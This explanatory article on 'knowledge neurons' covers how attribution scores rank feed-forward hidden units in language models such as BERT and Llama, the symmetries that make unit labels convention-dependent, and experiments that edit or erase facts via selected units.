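# Knowledge neurons and the symmetries of the feed-forward layer: when a ranking of hidden units means something

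## What are the hidden units of a feed-forward layer, and what does it mean to credit one with a fact?

A language model has tens or hundreds of thousands of small components called hidden units. A knowledge neuron is a hidden unit that a scoring method has picked out as responsible for the model's stating some fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a study of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, they named unit 2141 in layer 9 and unit 1122 in layer 10. They named four units for the fact that Kuwait is in Asia and three for the birthplace of the footballer Cao Yunding.

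A unit's number is its position in the file that stores the model's weights. Each of BERT's layers has 3,072 such units, and their order doesn't affect the model's computation. If someone swaps units 2141 and 7 in layer 9, along with all their weights, the model still gives the same answer to every prompt, but the sentence "unit 2141 of layer 9 helps to express the Dublin fact" becomes false. The units in one layer can be ordered in 3,072 factorial ways, a number with more than 9,000 digits, and in newer models the units' signs and scales are also open to choice. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, therefore calls the question "which neuron is this?" ill-posed until someone fixes a convention.

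The label identifies the same unit for anyone who downloads the file that Dai and colleagues used. Problems arise when people apply it to another copy of the model, or treat the ranking behind it as a finding about the model. We then need to ask separately whether the label still points to the same unit after somebody rewrites the model in an equivalent form, whether the units keep their places in the ranking whatever their labels, and whether the top-ranked units store the fact at all. The last question is still disputed. *Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that the units selected by Dai and colleagues' method only route information.

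### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

BERT and its successors are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token (768 numbers long in BERT-base, the version that Dai and colleagues studied). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the idea of this vector as a "residual stream", which every part of the model reads from and adds to. If $r$ is the vector, then one layer's work, as Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, set it out, comes to

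$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + a + y,$$

leaving aside some steps that normalise the vector's size. Here $a$ comes from the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and $y$ comes from the feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and turns the scores into probabilities. The final vector is thus a long sum, and this is why it makes sense to ask what any one term contributed.

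The feed-forward layer adds a sum of its own. It takes the token's vector $x$, computes thousands of numbers from it, one for each hidden unit, and projects them back to the original width. In the plain version, unit $i$ has input weights $k_i$, a constant $b_i$ and output weights $v_i$:

$$y = \sum_i h_i v_i, \qquad h_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The number $h_i$ is the unit's activation on this input, and the vector $v_i$ is its value vector. (Many models also add a constant vector to $y$, which belongs to no unit.) The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear. The original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and BERT uses a smoother variant called GELU. A unit affects the rest of the model only through the product $h_i v_i$. The input determines $h_i$, which scales the contribution, while the direction comes from $v_i$, which is the same for every input.

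Most current open models have a gated layer instead. It keeps the same sum for $y$ but computes each activation from two sets of input weights:

$$h_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x).$$

The first factor is the gate and the second is the linear branch. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several gated layers in a translation-style transformer. A gated layer has three weight matrices and a plain one has two, so he reduced the hidden units per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights the same. The gated versions predicted missing text better. SwiGLU, the variant with a Swish gate, lowered the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer did not explain why gating helped.

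The design spread anyway. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) report in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen2.5 and Yi models they examined all use SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma models use the same construction with a GELU gate. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) proposes a replacement for the Swish gate, but it changes only the function $\sigma$ and keeps the product.

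| Model | Feed-forward layer | Layers | Hidden units per layer | Hidden units in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | plain | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| GPT2-large | plain | 36 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| Llama-7B | gated | 32 | 11,008 | 352,256 |

In a plain layer with ReLU, an activation is never negative, so a unit can only add its value vector to the stream or add nothing. A gated unit's activation can be negative because its linear branch can take either sign. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, the same unit can therefore add its value vector in one context and subtract it in another. This makes "the most active unit" ambiguous, since an activation of −5 could be ranked above or below one of 3.

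### Why single units came to look like places where facts are kept

It is not obvious that any one of 36,864 units should have much to do with Dublin. The idea draws heavily on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They noticed that the plain formula nearly matches an older design, the key-value memory. Such a memory compares an incoming vector with a list of keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values stored beside the keys. A feed-forward layer does the same, except that its weights need not add up to 1. On this reading, each unit is a memory cell, with its input weights $k_i$ as the key and its output weights $v_i$ as the value.

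Geva and colleagues then examined which text activated the hidden units of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 units per layer. They sampled 160 units and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the fragments for every unit, and 3.6 on average. Unit 2989 of layer 13 responded to text that ends partway through a time range ("between 3 pm and 7"), and unit 1935 of layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

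The results for the value vectors were weaker. The team multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix to see which word it promoted most, then compared that word with the one that actually followed the unit's strongest trigger. In the lower ten layers, the two words almost never matched. In the upper layers, agreement rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but most units still had no match.

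Other results in the same paper fit poorly with the idea that each unit stores one fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer. In at least about 68% of the examples, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single unit in it. When a unit's top word did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. The experiments therefore support the view that units detect patterns, but provide little evidence about whether units store facts. Dai and colleagues added the step from patterns to facts, and presented it as a hypothesis.

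*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the per-unit reading of this formula with a per-layer reading, in which the key is the whole list of activations $(h_1, h_2, \ldots)$ and the output matrix as a whole maps it to a value. On the per-layer reading, a layer has infinitely many possible keys and a fact belongs to a pattern across thousands of units, so there is no reason to expect a short list of units responsible for it. Both readings describe the formula correctly, so the formula alone can't settle which is better. Later evidence counts against the simplest version of the per-unit view. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues that models have several interchangeable mechanisms for the same task.

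### Facts, scores and lists

Research on knowledge neurons needs a definition of "fact" that a program can test, and usually uses a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A prompt states the triple with the tail left blank ("The capital of Ireland is __"), and researchers credit the model with the fact if it fills the blank correctly. For models that write text from left to right, the prompt stops before the answer. Researchers call these prompts cloze tests, a term from psychology and language teaching.

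One prompt is a poor test of whether a unit is tied to a fact, because the unit may be responding to the wording. Dai and colleagues therefore used ParaRel, a dataset in which experts wrote several templates for each relation. They kept 34 relations with an average of 8.63 templates each, and filling in the names gave 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts. They acknowledged that each blank holds only a single word, and that a model's knowledge may show up in less direct ways than completing a sentence.

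An attribution score is a number that a method assigns to each hidden unit, for a given prompt and answer, to measure how much the unit contributed. Sorting the units by score gives a ranking, and keeping the first $k$ gives a top-$k$ list. The simplest score is the unit's activation. The KnowledgeDebugger tool uses it to show the ten value vectors with the highest activations in every layer. The weakness of activation as a measure of credit for a fact is that it ignores the answer, so the ten units are the same whether the researcher is interested in "Dublin" or "Cork". The score behind the two Dublin units depends on the answer, because it adds up the effect of small changes in a unit's activation on the probability of the correct word.

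Methods also differ in how they choose a cutoff. Yu and Ananiadou took the ten highest-scoring units in their comparisons. Dai and colleagues kept every unit whose score passed a threshold on enough of the prompts, an average of 4.13 units per fact. Crediting a unit with a fact therefore means reporting that it ranked near the top under one score, on one set of prompts, with one cutoff rule.

### What people do with the lists

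The first use of crediting hidden units with facts is to explain the model, and for many researchers it is enough to know which parts are involved when it recalls something. This research now covers much more than capitals and birthplaces. For example, *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) looks for the attention heads and neurons responsible for a model's knowledge of computer networks.

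Others want to change what a model states. Dai and colleagues tried to replace one fact with another by altering only the value vectors of the first fact's knowledge neurons. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of attempts, while the same operation on randomly chosen units never succeeded. They also tried to erase whole relations that involve personal information by setting the value vectors of 20 units to zero. For places of birth, this roughly doubled the model's perplexity on that relation and raised it by 1.1% on other relations. For places of work, perplexity on other relations rose by 10.1%. These trials were small, but they show the appeal of a short list of units, which is easy to edit.

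Researchers also use lists of units to make comparisons. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, used unit-level attribution to compare edits that worked with edits that failed, and according to Sweeney, researchers now carry ranked sets of neurons from one saved version of a model to another. Editing a single model requires only the unit's correct index in that model's file, but comparing two models requires "unit 2141" to mean the same thing in both.

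### Symmetry, invariant and equivariant

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a symmetry of a network function, in the strict sense, as a change $T$ to the model's weights $\theta$ that leaves its output $f(\theta, x)$ the same on every possible input $x$, so that $f(T(\theta), x) = f(\theta, x)$ for all $x$. Swapping two hidden units together with all their weights is an example. A quantity is invariant if a symmetry leaves it unchanged, and equivariant if the symmetry only reorders its values to match the new order of the units.

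A school register shows the difference. A teacher renumbers the pupils in a class. Their average height stays the same, so it is invariant. The number of the tallest pupil goes from 7 to 19, but only because that pupil's own number went from 7 to 19. The same child is still the tallest, and the answer is equivariant. For hidden units, if a reordering sends unit $i$ to position $\pi(i)$, a score $s$ is equivariant when

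$$s^{\text{new}}_{\pi(i)} = s^{\text{old}}_i \quad \text{for every unit } i.$$

Reordering the hidden units changes each unit's position but not its score, so the ranking of the units stays the same. The published label goes out of date, but anyone who knows the reordering can correct it.

Suppose the teacher also chooses a unit of length for each pupil and writes it beside the height. A child of 170 centimetres may be listed as 1.7 metres, next to a shorter child listed as 160 centimetres. The register still describes the same class, but a ranking by the figures alone can change whenever the units do, and a list matching old pupil numbers to new ones can't correct it. Similarly, in a gated layer, multiplying a unit's linear branch by some factor and dividing its value vector by the same factor changes $h_i$ but not the product $h_i v_i$.

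## How does the original knowledge-neuron method choose its units?

Dai and colleagues posted their paper in 2021 and published a revised version at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in May 2022. In the revision, they changed the cutoffs and experiments and toned down the claims. The 2021 abstract described the activation of knowledge neurons as "highly correlated" with the expression of facts. They changed this to "positively correlated" and called their studies preliminary. In both versions they studied BERT-base-cased, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters, so we can learn little about current models from the numbers. The method still matters because later researchers adopted its score and vocabulary.

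### The score

The method starts from a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and the correct answer. A special blank token marks where the answer should go, and each of BERT's feed-forward layers computes 3,072 activations for that token. Dai and colleagues score only these activations and ignore the same units' activations on the other words of the prompt.

One way to score a unit is by the gradient, which measures how much the probability of "Dublin" changes when the unit's activation changes slightly. The gradient is misleading when an effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Their solution, integrated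 gradients, adds up the gradients along the path from a baseline to the actual value. The baseline represents the absence of whatever is being credited. They designed the method for inputs such as the pixels of a photograph, where the baseline can be a black image.

Dai and colleagues applied the idea to hidden units and took an activation of zero as the baseline. Let $h_i$ be the unit's actual activation at the blank, and let $P(a)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the unit's activation is $a$. The score is

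$$\text{Attr}_i = h_i \int_0^1 P'(\alpha h_i)\, d\alpha,$$

where $P'$ is the gradient of the probability with respect to the activation. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its actual value. Multiplying by $h_i$ turns the average slope into a change in probability. A positive score means that the unit helped the correct answer, and a negative one means that it got in the way.

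In practice they replace the integral with a sum of 20 terms:

$$\text{Attr}_i \approx \frac{h_i}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20} h_i\right).$$

The method samples the gradient at 20 points, from 5% to 100% of the actual activation in steps of 5%. The approximation is decent but not exact. If the probability rose from 0 to 1 as the square of the activation, the sum would be 1.05 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues give 20 to 300 as the usual number of steps, so 20 is at the low end.

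*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024), which looks for units that serve the same fact in several languages, objects to the choice of zero on the grounds that a unit still carries information when its activation is zero. Zero does have a clear mechanical meaning in a feed-forward layer, because the unit then adds nothing to the residual stream. But it may be an unusual state for a unit that is normally active, and the model's behaviour there may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

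Integrated gradients also meet a requirement, set by Sundararajan and colleagues, that two networks with identical outputs give identical attributions to their inputs. This guarantee doesn't automatically extend to hidden units, because a hidden unit is part of one particular way of writing the network down.

### Does the method move one unit or a whole layer?

In the formula as Dai and colleagues wrote it, only unit $i$ moves, and every other unit is left to the model. The integral then has a simple answer. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

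$$\text{Attr}_i = P(h_i) - P(0),$$

which is the drop in the correct answer's probability if someone sets this one unit to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point about any case where only one variable differs from the baseline. Two runs of the model would give this number exactly, without any gradients, so a 20-step sum would be an odd way to compute it.

The alternative is to scale all the activations in a layer together and record each unit's gradient along the way. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, the method that Dai's team adapted, do this with attention weights. They multiply all of a layer's attention weights by $\alpha$, starting from a state in which no token attends to any other, and they also use 20 steps. When a whole layer of hidden units moves like this, the individual scores no longer equal the effect of removing each unit. Instead,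 the scores add up across the layer:

$$\sum_i \text{Attr}_i = P(\text{all units at their actual values}) - P(\text{all units at zero}).$$

The running time suggests that Dai and colleagues moved whole layers. They needed 13.3 seconds on average to find the units for a fact with nine prompts. Moving one layer at a time takes 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 passes through the model. Moving one unit at a time takes 36,864 × 20 × 9 passes, or about 6.6 million, which at the same speed would take more than 11 hours per fact. Hao and colleagues report about one second for a text of 128 tokens on an Nvidia V100 card, which also fits the whole-layer procedure. These timings are indirect evidence, but it is hard to see how moving one unit at a time could have been fast enough.

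The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose that units A and B can each produce most of the answer alone, while unit C adds a little:

$$P = 0.6\,(a + b - ab) + 0.1\,c,$$

with all three activations equal to 1. If we set A to zero, nothing changes, because B does the same job. The single-unit scores are therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for C, and C comes first. If all three rise from zero together, A and B get 0.3 each and C gets 0.1, so C comes last. Models with a lot of redundancy should produce many such cases. A reader who takes a whole-layer score to be the effect of deleting the unit will be wrong in just these cases.

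*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) instead moves the network's input from a baseline to its actual value and lets the hidden activations follow. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that an activation may then go up and down instead of rising steadily. The same paper gives a counterexample to an earlier claim that a short list of axioms admits only methods based on steady paths, and repairs the claim with an extra axiom. Even the repaired claim allows many paths. Sundararajan and colleagues argue separately for the straight path, where everything rises in proportion, because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable variables.

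### From scores to a set of units

Dai and colleagues use the term "false positives" for units that respond only to a prompt's wording. They expected different wordings to activate different false positives but the same units that express the fact.

The paraphrases come from ParaRel, which has 38 relations with between 2 and 20 templates each. The templates for the relation between a product and its maker include "[X] is produced by [Y]", "[X] is a product of [Y]" and "[Y] and its product [X]". The team dropped relations with fewer than four templates, which left 34 relations and about nine prompts per fact. The 2021 version used a random sample of 50 facts per relation, far fewer than the published study used.

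The selection then goes as follows:

1. For each prompt, score all 36,864 hidden units.
2. Find the highest score on that prompt and keep every unit that scores more than 0.2 times as much.
3. Across all prompts for the fact, keep the units that passed on more than a set share of them, initially 70%.
4. Adjust that share until the average number of units per fact lies between two and five.

With nine prompts and a share of 70%, a unit has to pass on at least seven. If the highest score on one of these prompts is 0.10, every unit above 0.02 passes, however many there are. A unit that ranks fifth on all nine prompts can therefore be selected, while one that ranks first on four but fails on the other five is excluded.

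The result is a set of units with no fixed size and no order. The procedure never combines a unit's nine scores into a single score that could rank the final units, and the paper's examples list them by layer. The cutoff also depends on the strongest unit. If only that unit's score doubled, the cutoff would double too and some other units would drop out, whereas a list of the top five would stay the same. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies the same formula to image models, also with 20 steps, but takes the five highest-scoring units for each image.

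Step 4 also influences the average of 4.13 units per fact, because the team tuned the procedure to give a number in that range. The average therefore isn't good evidence of how compactly BERT handles facts. In 2021, Dai and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.3 times the highest score and a share of 50%, and found 5.99 units per fact. The experiment can show that a few units have a measurable effect, but not that four is the right number.

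### What the selected units did

For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same selection with each unit's raw activation as its score, and tuned the selection to give sets of similar size.

| Published result | Units chosen by attribution | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Units per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Units shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Units shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
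| Change in the correct answer's probability, units set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Ranking units by raw activation mostly picks out those that are highly active regardless of the question. Two facts from different relations share almost half of their units under this ranking, but almost none under attribution. This is good evidence that the attribution score depends on what is being asked.

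The changes in probability are relative. If BERT gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60, a typical fall of 29% lowers it to about 0.43, so the model still largely retains the fact.

The gap between 29.03% and 1.47% is also not very surprising. The score adds up how the correct answer's probability grows as activations rise from zero, and the test sets activations back to zero and measures the same probability. Units chosen by this score would almost certainly beat units chosen without regard to the answer. Doubling the activations is a somewhat better test, because it goes beyond the range that the score covers.

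In the 2021 version, Dai and colleagues instead changed the units for one fact and compared the effect on that fact with the effect on an unrelated one. Zeroing the units lowered the probability of the right answer by 37.03% for the intended fact and 0.39% for the unrelated one. Doubling them raised it by 46.42% for the intended fact and lowered it by 0.15% for the unrelated one. They concluded that knowledge neurons are exclusive to their facts.

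Their own examples suggest a looser link between units and facts. In 2021 they listed four units for the fact that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan: unit 1547 in layer 8, units 1738 and 2141 in layer 9, and unit 1122 in layer 10. Units 2141 and 1122 are the same two that they later listed for Dublin. Unit 1122 is also in their list for the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik, which is Vienna. These units seem more naturally connected with capitals, or with naming cities, than with Ireland. The average overlap of 1.23 units between facts with the same relation also suggests this.

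Another experiment from 2021 used sentences that had not been used to select the neurons. For each fact, the team collected ten sentences from the Bing search engine that contained both the head and the tail (Azerbaijan and Baku, say) and blanked out the tail. They collected ten more that contained only the head and blanked out a random word, and drew another ten at random. The fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.451 on the sentences with both head and tail, 0.020 on those with only the head, and −0.018 on the random ones.

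This comparison is weak by itself, since only the first kind of sentence has the answer behind the blank. A unit that responds whenever BERT is about to name a city would give the same averages. The individual sentences are more informative. With Baku blanked out, the Azerbaijan units averaged 9.40 on a sentence that calls Baku the capital and largest city of the country, but 0.54 on "Time for sunrise in Baku – Azerbaijan". The answer is the same in both, so the units respond to something about the relation as well. But these examples are hand-picked extremes for a few facts, and they don't show whether the units respond to "capital of Azerbaijan" or to "capital of some country".

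An independent open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, used the 2021 cutoffs on BERT-base-uncased, a related model that ignores capital letters. The results look broadly similar, except that suppressing a fact's units did more damage to supposedly unrelated facts. According to the replication's notes, this may be because the "unrelated" prompts sometimes expressed the same fact. The code also covers GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, where it scores the units at the last position of the prompt. For larger models, researchers have since proposed scores that take less compute.

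### Rewriting and erasing facts

Written out for a single unit with value vector $v_i$, the rule by which Dai and colleagues replaced one answer with another is

$$v_i^{\text{new}} = v_i - e_{\text{old}} + 8\,e_{\text{new}},$$

where $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the two answers' word embeddings, the vectors that represent those words in BERT. The model reuses its word embeddings when it scores possible answers, so adding a word's embedding to the residual stream tends to raise that word's score. The edit changes the unit's contribution by

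$$h_i\,(8\,e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}),$$

which means that it has little effect on prompts where the unit is nearly inactive. It also means that the factor of 8 only makes sense for a unit with a given sign and scale.

The edit changed BERT's prediction in 48.5% of cases: to the intended answer in 34.4%, and to a third word in about 14%. The 2021 version had no factor of 8 and gave only three worked examples. In one, BERT completed "Steve Jobs works for" with "Microsoft", and changing four value vectors corrected this to "Apple".

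To erase a whole relation, the 2021 team selected the units that belonged to the sets of at least five of its facts, and replaced their value vectors with the embedding of BERT's placeholder for unknown words. They then measured how often BERT still gave the right answer, and its perplexity on prompts about other relations.

| Relation (2021 version) | Units changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity on other relations, before | Perplexity on other relations, after |
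|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 6 | 2.62% | 1.08% | 123.1 | 131.6 |
| Citizenship | 18 | 43.33% | 26.44% | 142.0 | 144.7 |
| Occupation | 9 | 1.09% | 0.55% | 121.9 | 126.5 |
| Place of work | 27 | 32.40% | 12.80% | 135.7 | 154.2 |

BERT almost never gave the right answer for birthplaces and occupations, so there was little to erase. Citizenship is the most convincing case, because accuracy fell sharply with little damage elsewhere. Accuracy on places of work fell by more than half, but perplexity on other relations rose by nearly 14%.

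The published version measures the loss by perplexity instead of accuracy, and on that measure birthplaces look like the clearest success. But according to the 2021 accuracy figures, BERT seldom got birthplaces right even before the loss.

Dai and colleagues acknowledged several limits besides their reliance on single-word blanks. They studied facts about named things because these are specific and easy to check, and left other kinds of knowledge for later. They also left open whether a model can use its stored knowledge more generally, such as in reasoning, and how knowledge neurons work in multilingual models.

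## Which other scores are used to rank units in today's language models?

Dai and colleagues' method takes a lot of computation in a large model. Even if it moves a whole layer at a time, Llama-7B's 32 layers need 32 × 20 = 640 forward and backward passes for a single prompt, and each pass takes about 60 times as much computation as in BERT. Moving its 352,256 units one by one would take about 7 million passes. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) cites the amount of computation as a problem for models with 4 to 20 billion weights. Some researchers have therefore switched to scores that need less computation, while others have kept integrated gradients and changed the baseline, the target answer or the selection rule.

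### One backward pass instead of hundreds

The simplest substitute is gradient times activation:

$$s_i = h_i \,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}.$$

Here $F$ is the quantity to explain, usually the answer's log probability or its logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability). One backward pass gives the gradients for all units in all layers. The score estimates how much $F$ would fall if the unit were set to zero, assuming that $F$ changes linearly between zero and the actual activation. Dai and colleagues' 20-step sum reduces to the same formula with only one step.

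The estimate is poor where $F$ is not linear in the activation. Like the plain gradient, the score is zero once an effect has levelled off. If $F$ grows with the square of the activation, the score is twice the true effect. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, adds that later layers can offset a change, so researchers usually check gradient rankings by intervening on the model.

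A variant called attribution patching compares two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, and replaces $h_i$ in the formula with the difference $h_i(x) - h_i(x')$, so units that are equally active on both prompts score zero. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to find the units behind particular tasks. For example, when the prompts differ only in whether they contain "key" or "keys", a unit scores highly if its activation differs between them and the model's choice of verb is sensitive to that activation.

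Both factors in the formula, the activation and the gradient, seem to be useful. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight scores for finding groups of related units across a million prompts. On its measure of coverage, the first 10,000 groups reached 9.94% with activation times gradient and 6.31% with the gradient alone. The scores based only on activations did much worse than any score with a gradient.

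### Straightening the model before taking the gradient

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a method called RelP, which keeps the single backward pass but changes how the gradient flows. The model runs as usual. On the way back, RelP treats some quantities as constants: the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the factor $\text{sigmoid}(z)$ in the Swish function $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two branches together, as in a gated layer. The score is then

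$$s_i = h_i \,\frac{\partial F_{\text{straightened}}}{\partial h_i}.$$

Two of these rules give the same result as integrated gradients applied to the same small step. As $z$ goes from zero to its actual value, the average slope of the Swish function is exactly $\text{sigmoid}(z)$, the factor that RelP holds constant. For a product $ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 6 for each input, a total of 12, although the product is 6. Halving the gradients gives each input 3, which is also what integrated gradients assigns it when both inputs rise from zero together.

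The team tested the ranking on Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They kept the top-ranked units and set every other unit to its average activation. About 200 units reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing the same units eliminated nearly all of it. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting and used one backward pass instead of ten.

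They also studied the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which is closer to the topic of knowledge neurons. RelP selected 257 units, from which the team picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single unit, number 8079 in layer 23, changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that the unit helps the model get from a state to its capital, but it would be odd to credit it with the fact about Texas in particular, since it does the same for other states.

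RelP sometimes picks out mostly the same units as another score. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of grammar in Pythia-1B, found that RelP and an eight-step version of integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 units. Both scores placed all 18 units of the study's final circuit in their top 35.

A list of 257 units is still hard to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the next step. ADAG keeps units whose RelP score exceeds 0.5% of the combined logits of the model's top five next words, and links them in a graph. It then describes each unit by two lists of numbers. One records how much each earlier token contributed to the unit's activation, and the other how much the unit contributed to each possible next word:

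$$\text{input}_t = x_t \cdot \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_t}, \qquad \text{output}_w = h_i\,\frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_w}{\partial h_i}.$$

Units with similar lists go into the same cluster, and a language model writes a description of each cluster. On the Dallas task, a second model used the descriptions to predict how much the clusters would contribute to each next word. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the actual contributions, compared with 0.65 when people wrote the descriptions. The two sets of descriptions of what activates the clusters did about equally well (0.77 and 0.78).

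In ADAG's results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the layer-0 unit that contributed most to the next word was at an earlier token more than half of the time. Older rankings that score units only at the blank or the last token of the prompt would miss these contributions. Unit-level graphs now take little enough compute to be used on much larger models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), for example, uses them to look for units connected with expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B.

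### Scoring what a unit writes

Yu and Ananiadou avoided gradients altogether. Their score takes the residual stream just before a feed-forward layer adds its output, adds one unit's contribution $h_i v_i$, and measures the change in the log probability of the answer $w$:

$$s_i = \log p(w \mid r + a + h_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid r + a).$$

Each probability comes from applying the model's output matrix directly to the vector, as if the model ended there. This needs only one forward pass per prompt, plus some multiplication.

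A small example from their paper shows why neither the activation nor the value vector is enough alone. In a vocabulary of four words with logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first word has a probability of 0.03. A unit that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the logits raises that probability to 0.20. Doubling the unit's activation doubles the additions, which raises the probability to 0.64. If the doubled activation is negative, the probability falls almost to zero. A unit that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has the same effect as one that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1, because only the differences between the additions affect the probabilities.

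For the comparison, they collected 1,350 prompts for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, with answers that were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They zeroed the parameters of the ten units that each score ranked highest. In the table, a larger fall means a better score. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the correct answer comes first among the model's predictions, 1/2 if second, and so on.

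| Score used to choose ten units | GPT2-large: reciprocal rank | GPT2-large: probability | GPT2-large: log probability | Llama-7B: reciprocal rank | Llama-7B: probability | Llama-7B: log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No units removed | 0.361 | 7.1% | −3.15 | 0.551 | 21.5% | −2.24 |
| Increase in log probability | 0.201 | 3.4% | −4.06 | 0.312 | 9.2% | −3.91 |
| Log probability from $h_i v_i$ alone | 0.214 | 3.6% | −3.91 | 0.339 | 10.8% | −3.35 |
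| Increase in probability | 0.219 | 3.7% | −3.92 | 0.345 | 10.0% | −3.57 |
| Length of $v_i$ | 0.363 | 7.1% | −3.14 | 0.549 | 21.3% | −2.25 |
| Size of $h_i$ | 0.439 | 8.6% | −3.10 | 0.529 | 22.9% | −2.35 |
| 1 / rank of the answer under $v_i$ | 0.306 | 5.8% | −3.40 | 0.493 | 18.1% | −2.49 |
| Size of $h_i$ × length of $v_i$ | 0.394 | 8.1% | −3.06 | 0.523 | 22.6% | −2.39 |
| Size of $h_i$ × 1 / rank of the answer | 0.232 | 4.0% | −3.80 | 0.389 | 13.0% | −3.06 |

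All the scores that did well take the answer into account. Removing the most active units made the correct answer slightly more probable in both models. The best score was only slightly ahead of the next two, and the authors acknowledge that they still needed to compare it with gradient and causal methods.

The choice between probability and log probability affects which layers the top-ranked units come from. Yu and Ananiadou followed the straight line from a prompt's first vector to its final one in 60 steps. Log probability rose steadily over the first 40 steps, while probability rose mainly over the last 20. Ranking by probability therefore favours units in the deepest layers of Llama-7B, from 23 to 31, while ranking by log probability also includes units from layer 17 onwards.

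They argue that a few units carry much of the effect, because the top 100 feed-forward units have about the same total score as all the units together. This comparison is misleading because negative scores cancel most of the positive ones in the total over all units. For capitals in Llama-7B, that total is 5.1 and the top 100 add up to 6.3, but the positive scores add up to 77.6, so the negative scores must add up to about −72.5. The top 100 supply only 8% of the positive total.

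### Units that activate other units

A unit can also matter because it activates another unit later on. Yu and Ananiadou call units that directly promote the answer "value neurons", and units that help to activate them "query neurons". If $j$ is a value neuron and $i$ is an earlier unit, the query score is

$$q_{ij} = k_j \cdot (h_i v_i).$$

This score uses the input weights $k_j$ of the value neuron $j$, and the activation $h_i$ and output weights of the query neuron $i$. The query neuron's input weights affect the score only through $h_i$. Since $k_j$ determines which vectors activate unit $j$, a large score means that unit $i$ pushes the residual stream in a direction that activates $j$.

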